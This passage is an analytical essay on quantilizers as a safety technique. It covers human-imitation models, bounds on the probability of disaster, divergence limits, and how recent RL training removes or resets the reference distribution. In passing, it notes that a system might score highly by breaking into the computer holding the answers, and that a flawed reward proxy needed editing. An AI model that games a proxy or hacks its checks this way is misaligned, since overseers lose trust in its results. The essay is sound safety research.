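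A quantilizer selects from the variety in human behaviour, so the imitation model has to get the whole distribution right, not only the average. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. On people whose choices it had not seen, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models designed for the individual experiments. Centaur's gain of 0.14 over Llama is 140 times the loss from mixing in F, which suggests that this measure could easily miss an F.

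Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur with its own earlier choices fed back as input. In a game with two slot machines, its average score was 54.1 with a standard deviation of 2.89, close to the human figures of 52.8 and 2.90. In another task, its runs showed the same variety of learning strategies, and mixtures of them, as people do.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice from that person's history is much easier than producing a series of human-like choices. In one of their tests, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swap. A rule that simply repeats the person's last choice predicts most trials correctly, but when it generates its own choices, it never adapts to the swap. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the old option to the end.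 Llama without Centaur's extra training behaved more like the simulated learner the researchers used as their standard, although it predicted individual choices less well.

In the slot-machine game, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur lacked the human tendency to explore more when more turns remain. Binz and colleagues reported human levels of exploration in the same game, but the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the model chose the better machine on each turn. For a quantilizer, free-running behaviour matters, since the system's own past actions soon make up most of the history from which the model predicts.

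*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur models behaviour without the cognition behind it. A quantilizer needs only the probabilities, but there is less reason to trust them in situations no experiment covered without some account of how people decide. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable and describes Centaur's data as often hard to distinguish from human data, but it still calls for continual calibration against new human data.

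Simulated survey participants tend to vary too little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions, then had the model and the person answer new ones. Across 19 studies, the simulated answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human ones on 154 of 164 measures. The correlation between a person and their "digital twin" averaged only 0.20, and the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the real people. Centaur gave worse results than GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same clustering around the middle in answers about trust in health care. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports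 that twins can reproduce average effects but reveal little about which people differ from the average.

*SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions where people disagree, and less accurate where people agree. This favours using a base model as the reference, since quantilizing helps most where people differ.

A model with too little variety mostly reduces performance rather than safety. Suppose the scores of human actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The model overestimates the probability of a score by at most a factor of 1.25, at the mean, so the bound rises only from 1/q to 1.25/q. The top tenth of the model's actions has an average score of 1.40, compared with 1.75 for human actions. A model with a standard deviation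 of 1.25 would be more dangerous, because the factor by which it overestimates the probability of a score grows without limit as scores become more extreme. At four human standard deviations above the mean, the factor is already 14.

The twins were also too rational, which is a worse sign. Their answers reflected facts that their humans didn't know, matched the textbook answer more often, and were more likely to involve choosing what to watch online to influence later recommendations. If a high-scoring action is rare among people only because few of them would think of it, a model with this bias will overestimate its probability, and the quantilizer will select it.

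None of this shows how a model treats very rare actions, which samples of people usually miss too. The 19 studies by Peng and colleagues averaged about 710 participants, so an answer that one person in 1,000 gives would typically appear less than once per study.

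## Tasks that humans rarely or never accomplish

Even a perfect model of human behaviour would limit what a quantilizer can do. If people almost never accomplish a task, the actions that accomplish it are rare under γ, and the quantilizer will rarely choose them unless q is very low. But lowering q weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

### The price of a rare success

Suppose the reference distribution solves a task with probability s and causes a disaster with probability d. A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so it solves the task with probability at most s/q. Near-certain success therefore requires a q of about s or lower. The probability of disaster can likewise rise to as much as d/q, which is d/s when q = s.

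If s is one in a million and d is one in a billion, d/s is 0.1% per decision, so the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 decisions could be 63%. The system also needs about a million samples from γ per decision. If generating and scoring each sample takes ten seconds, one machine needs 116 days to make one decision.

Settling for a lower success rate doesn't help. With a q of two in a million, the system solves the task at most half the time, and the bound on disaster falls to 0.05% per attempt. But the system needs at least two attempts on average for each success, so the bound per success is no better than before.

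If the designers want the guarantee to keep the chance of disaster per decision at or below t, q must be at least d/t, so the system can reliably solve only tasks for which s is at least d/t. When d is one in a billion and t is one in a million, these are tasks that actions sampled from γ already solve at least once in a thousand attempts.

A commenter on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* makes the same point about curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Designers can't restrict a system to likely actions if they want it to do something unlikely. They could have it take a 99th-percentile human action at every step, but 100 such steps could make the whole sequence 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the human distribution. The commenter thinks this might still have some benefit, since curing cancer requires leaving the human distribution anyway, but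 the quantilizer's guarantee wouldn't apply.

### When the risk is below the bound

The actual risk is the γ-probability of the disasters in the top q fraction, divided by q. It reaches 0.1% only if every disaster scores at least as well as the genuine solutions. If the disasters all score lower, a quantilizer with q = s never causes one. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is disastrous, the risk stays at one in a billion.

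For a Sudoku, the risk is probably far below the bound, since a correct grid is no more dangerous than an incorrect one. The risk may be closer to the bound for a plan to cure a disease that no researcher has been able to cure, because the plan could require the same unusual control over biology as one that causes serious harm.

The designers would have trouble measuring either probability. To be 95% confident that d is at most one in a billion, they would need about three billion independent decisions without a disaster. They could instead inspect known solutions, and 3,000 harmless ones would be good evidence that at most about 0.1% of solutions are disastrous. But if nobody has solved the task, they have no solutions to inspect.

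The proxy also has to score genuine solutions higher than false ones. Suppose γ contains ten false solutions for every genuine one, and the false ones score just as well. The quantilizer then succeeds at most one time in eleven, however low q is. This is why rare successes are easiest to select in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

### A Sudoku that the imitator can't solve

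So far s has been the rate at which humans succeed, but a quantilizer samples from an imitation model, which may succeed much less often. In Taylor's example, a human and a machine can both solve a Sudoku, but the machine can't solve it the way a human would. The machine learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, but its imitations usually contain mistakes because it can't follow their reasoning. If it gets each of 50 empty squares right 76% of the time, independently, it completes the puzzle correctly about once in a million attempts.

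A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its reference needs a q of about one in a million, even though people solve the puzzle easily and the machine could solve it by ordinary search. If the model reproduces human disasters more accurately than successes, d stays the same while s falls sharply, so d/s can be much higher for the model than for the people it imitates.

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a case in which s falls to zero. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but needs ten seconds to stack them. If the person never takes ten seconds, the robot minimizes its KL divergence from the person's behaviour by failing every time. That policy has a divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, whereas any policy that sometimes stacks the blocks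 has an infinite divergence. A quantilizer that uses the robot's failures as its reference distribution never stacks the blocks, whatever the value of q.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. Another AI system, the evaluator, sees outputs from both and guesses who produced each one. The machine's only aim is to pass for the person. The person must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for the machine. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. With the Sudoku, they might try digits in a fixed order and backtrack after each contradiction, instead of looking for clever deductions.

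This could raise s from one in a million to nearly 1 without a low q. It also keeps the machine from optimizing for any effect on the world, since only the person thinks about how to accomplish the task. But the person has to understand what lets the evaluator identify them, so the evaluator needs to explain its guesses or give detailed feedback. The method also works only if the person and the machine share some way of doing the task. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, for example, they share no way of moving. For tasks beyond this overlap, Christiano relies on building up ability in stages, which he is less certain would work.

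### What a weaker divergence buys

The designers could instead keep the poor imitation and replace the ratio cap with a limit on a Rényi divergence of lower order. For the same s and d as before, the next table shows the highest probability of a solution, or of a disaster, that each kind of limit allows when the policy departs from γ only to make that one outcome more likely.

| Order of the divergence | Solution, limit ln 10 | Disaster, limit ln 10 | Solution, limit ln 1,000,000 | Disaster, limit ln 1,000,000 |
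|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (ratio cap) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.3% | 0.0095% | 100% | 3.2% |
| 1 (KL) | 20% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

If the reference distribution solves a task one time in a million, replacing a ratio cap of 10 with a KL limit of ln 10 raises the maximum success rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 20%. But KL barely distinguishes that solution from a one-in-a-billion disaster. A policy that always causes the disaster has a divergence only 6.9 nats higher than one that always finds the solution.

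If the system has to succeed every time, using a divergence of lower order has no benefit. If γ succeeds with probability s, the policy that copies γ but discards every failure multiplies the probability of each solution by 1/s. Its divergence from γ is therefore ln(1/s) at every order, and no policy that always succeeds has a lower one. When s is one in a million, the designers need a limit of ln 1,000,000 whatever the order, and the ratio cap allows by far the least risk at that limit.

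A lower order also does not determine how the system solves the puzzle. The system may use particular ways of filling in the grid far more often than the imitation did. This doesn't matter for a Sudoku, but it would if breaking into the computer that holds the answers were one of the high-scoring methods.

### Is a quantilizer an optimizer with a short output?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer whose plans can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long. If q is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. Both halves of the argument are accurate up to a constant number of bits.

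1. The quantilizer does roughly as well as the optimizer if γ is the earlier default that makes shorter programs more likely.
2. The optimizer can number a list of pseudo-random samples from γ. One of the first few million is almost certain to be in the top millionth, and about 20 bits are enough to give its position. So the optimizer does roughly as well as the quantilizer.

The critics infer that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI system's output, an approach that safety researchers had already considered and mostly found unsatisfactory.

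The second half works for any γ, but the first assumes that γ consists of something like random programs. If a robot has to make coffee, almost all random motor commands make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely low q to make coffee. If γ instead consists of the commands people give when steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed half the time, then q = 0.25 is enough to succeed every time, provided the proxy scores successes above failures. This is equivalent to an optimizer with a 2-bit output, but the 2 bits only choose among things that a person might have done.

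The number of bits therefore measures how strongly the quantilizer selects among the options that γ provides. In the earlier example, the solution needs about 20 bits of selection and the disaster about 30. This 10-bit difference corresponds to the factor of a thousand in d/s. With random programs, the disaster could need less selection than the solution. For example, if a harmful program of 25 bits scores highest and the shortest useful one has 30 bits, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻³⁰ always runs the harmful one.

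The equivalence also applies only to the system's outputs. A powerful optimizer that searches for the best 2 bits could affect the world through the search itself, for instance by accessing memory in a pattern that corrupts nearby data. A procedure that only draws samples and scores them is less likely to do this.

### Starting from more capable people

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that quantilizing takes about 1/q samples to gain only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so training a larger model for longer may be a more efficient use of compute.

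Conditioning γ on unusual ability reduces the number of samples the system needs. If only the most capable 1% of people ever solve the task, having the imitation model predict only these people raises s from one in a million to one in 10,000, so the system needs about 10,000 samples per decision instead of a million.

The effect on risk depends on who causes the disasters. If disasters are equally common among people of all abilities, d stays at one in a billion and d/s falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. If only the most capable people can cause them, d rises a hundredfold along with s, and d/s stays at 0.1%. So conditioning on ability makes reliable success safer only if disasters depend less on that ability than solutions do. Conditioning on both ability and caution might work better, if the designers' model can recognize caution.

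Giving people tools or more time can raise s much further. Christiano suggests that a system could imitate a person who is helped by another AI system. For example, one system could carry out a robot's basic movements while a person combines them into a complex task, and a second system could learn to do what the person did. Suppose such help raises s to 0.1 and d to one in a million. Disasters become a thousand times as common, but d/s falls to 0.001%, a hundredth of its original value.

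These numbers assume that the designers can measure the new d. Evidence about unaided people is no longer enough to determine it, and confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million still takes about three million harmless decisions. The tool should also resemble a proof checker rather than the traders' software, which searched for high proxy scores.

### Replacing the reference and repeating

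The designers could also quantilize, train a new model on the result, and use it as the next reference. Write γ₀ for the original reference and γₖ for the distribution after k rounds. Each round gives

γₖ₊₁(a) ≤ γₖ(a)/q,

so after n rounds no action is more than 1/qⁿ times as likely as it was under γ₀. For ten rounds at q = 0.5, this is the earlier ratio of 1,024. If the proxy stays the same and each model copies its target exactly, this is the same as quantilizing once with q = 1/1,024, because the top half of the top half is the top quarter, and so on.

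Repeated rounds need far fewer draws than direct sampling. Each round needs about two draws for every output it keeps, so 20 rounds reach a ratio of a million with about 40 draws per kept output, whereas direct sampling needs a million. However, the designers must run 20 rounds of training, and each round can introduce copying errors. If each new model gives a certain harmful action 10% too much probability, the errors together multiply that action's probability by 6.7.

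Rare solutions are also hard to find in the first place. If the first round draws 20,000 samples and keeps half, it has only a 2% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million solution. If it draws none, later rounds can reach one only if the proxy rewards partial progress and the trained model generalizes from it. The new solutions may then come from the model's generalization, and the record of human behaviour gives little evidence about how harmful they are.

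Designers could reassess the average hidden cost after every round and treat each new distribution as the trusted one, but they would need new evidence about rare disasters each time.

### What recent training methods do with their reference

Developers of language models now face a version of the same problem. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks whether the model solved a mathematics problem or wrote code that passes tests, and training makes successful answers more likely. The reference is usually the model at the start of training, which developers use mainly to keep training stable rather than as a record of safe human behaviour.

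Some training methods no longer penalize divergence from a reference distribution. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025) has no KL penalty. It compares each token's new probability only with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch, and gives no further reward for raising the ratio of the two above a set limit. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives DAPO's upper limit as 1.28. This slows each change without limiting the total, since ten successive increases of 28% multiply a probability by almost 12. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, also removes the KL penalty.

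Other methods keep the penalty but update the reference during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model.

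NVIDIA used the same technique in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a penalty weight of only 0.0001. At that weight, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million solution certain (13.8 nats) would be about 0.0014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct mathematics answer (before the algorithm rescales rewards). Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours.

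The first run ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. The researchers replaced the reference, reset the optimizer and continued with the same settings. Scores then rose again. In the third run the model began repeating itself without ending its answers, so they added a penalty for answers that didn't finish properly. They replaced the reference again in the sixth and seventh runs. Over the whole process, average first-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

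This is good evidence that moving the reference helps a model continue to learn, but the reset matters to a designer who needs a human-like γ, because it removes the limit just when the limit starts to bind. Under a KL limit of ln 10, one stage can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to 13%, as in the table above. After a reset, making that action certain takes only another ln(1/0.13), or about 2.04 nats, which is within the same limit. Under a ratio cap of 10, the same change would take nine stages.

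When the repeated answers revealed a flaw in the proxy, the researchers edited the reward. Editing the reward is reasonable when failures are frequent, visible and harmless, but it can't replace the reference distribution's protection against rare disasters.

### Does training go beyond the reference?

A model may stay within the limit even after it is removed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more common. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability s per attempt has a 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, which is 72% when s = 0.005 and k = 256.

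The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

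Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On one set of grade-school problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. The evidence that the trained model's answers were already likely under the base model is weaker. It comes from 16 answers by each model to each of two problems, and it relies on average probability per token, which can hide a large change in the probability of a long answer.

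These results are encouraging for quantilizers on problems where s is high enough for modest selection to greatly improve the chance of success. Across six training algorithms, first-attempt accuracy on held-out problems was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. A checker that always recognized a correct answer could therefore do much better by selecting from 256 base-model samples than the trained models did with one answer. Such selection makes any disaster at most 256 times as likely, so a d of one in a billion would rise to at most about one in 4 million. We can infer little from these results about problems that the base model would solve once in a million attempts, because the tests used at most a few thousand.

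Researchers still dispute whether the limit is permanent. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could overcome it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, usually one that moves from easier to harder problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. NVIDIA's large gains on logic puzzles don't settle the question because they are gains in first-attempt scores, which also rise when a model becomes more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. If the newer claim is correct, training can find solutions that are practically absent from the reference distribution, and a guarantee based on that distribution provides no useful assurance about them.

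The two groups also disagree about the KL penalty. NVIDIA found that a small one kept the model's answers varied and training stable. Yue and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. The models they started from may explain the difference. NVIDIA thinks the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models, whereas its own model had already learned to write out its reasoning.

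*The Choice of Divergence* addresses the loss of variety with measures that include samples from the base model. One is *forward KL*, which averages ln(γ(a)/S(a)) under γ, so it penalizes a policy for dropping actions that the reference often takes. This could keep s from falling on problems that the model already solves, but it hardly protects against rare disasters. A policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action half the time and otherwise copies γ has a forward KL of only about 0.69 nats, and making the action rarer under γ would barely change this.

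Yue and colleagues did find that one method, *distillation*, clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. For a quantilizer, distillation could turn a task with a negligible s into one that needs little selection. But the new solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so evidence about human behaviour doesn't cover them. NVIDIA's starting model was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so its reference was no longer purely human-like even before the first reset.
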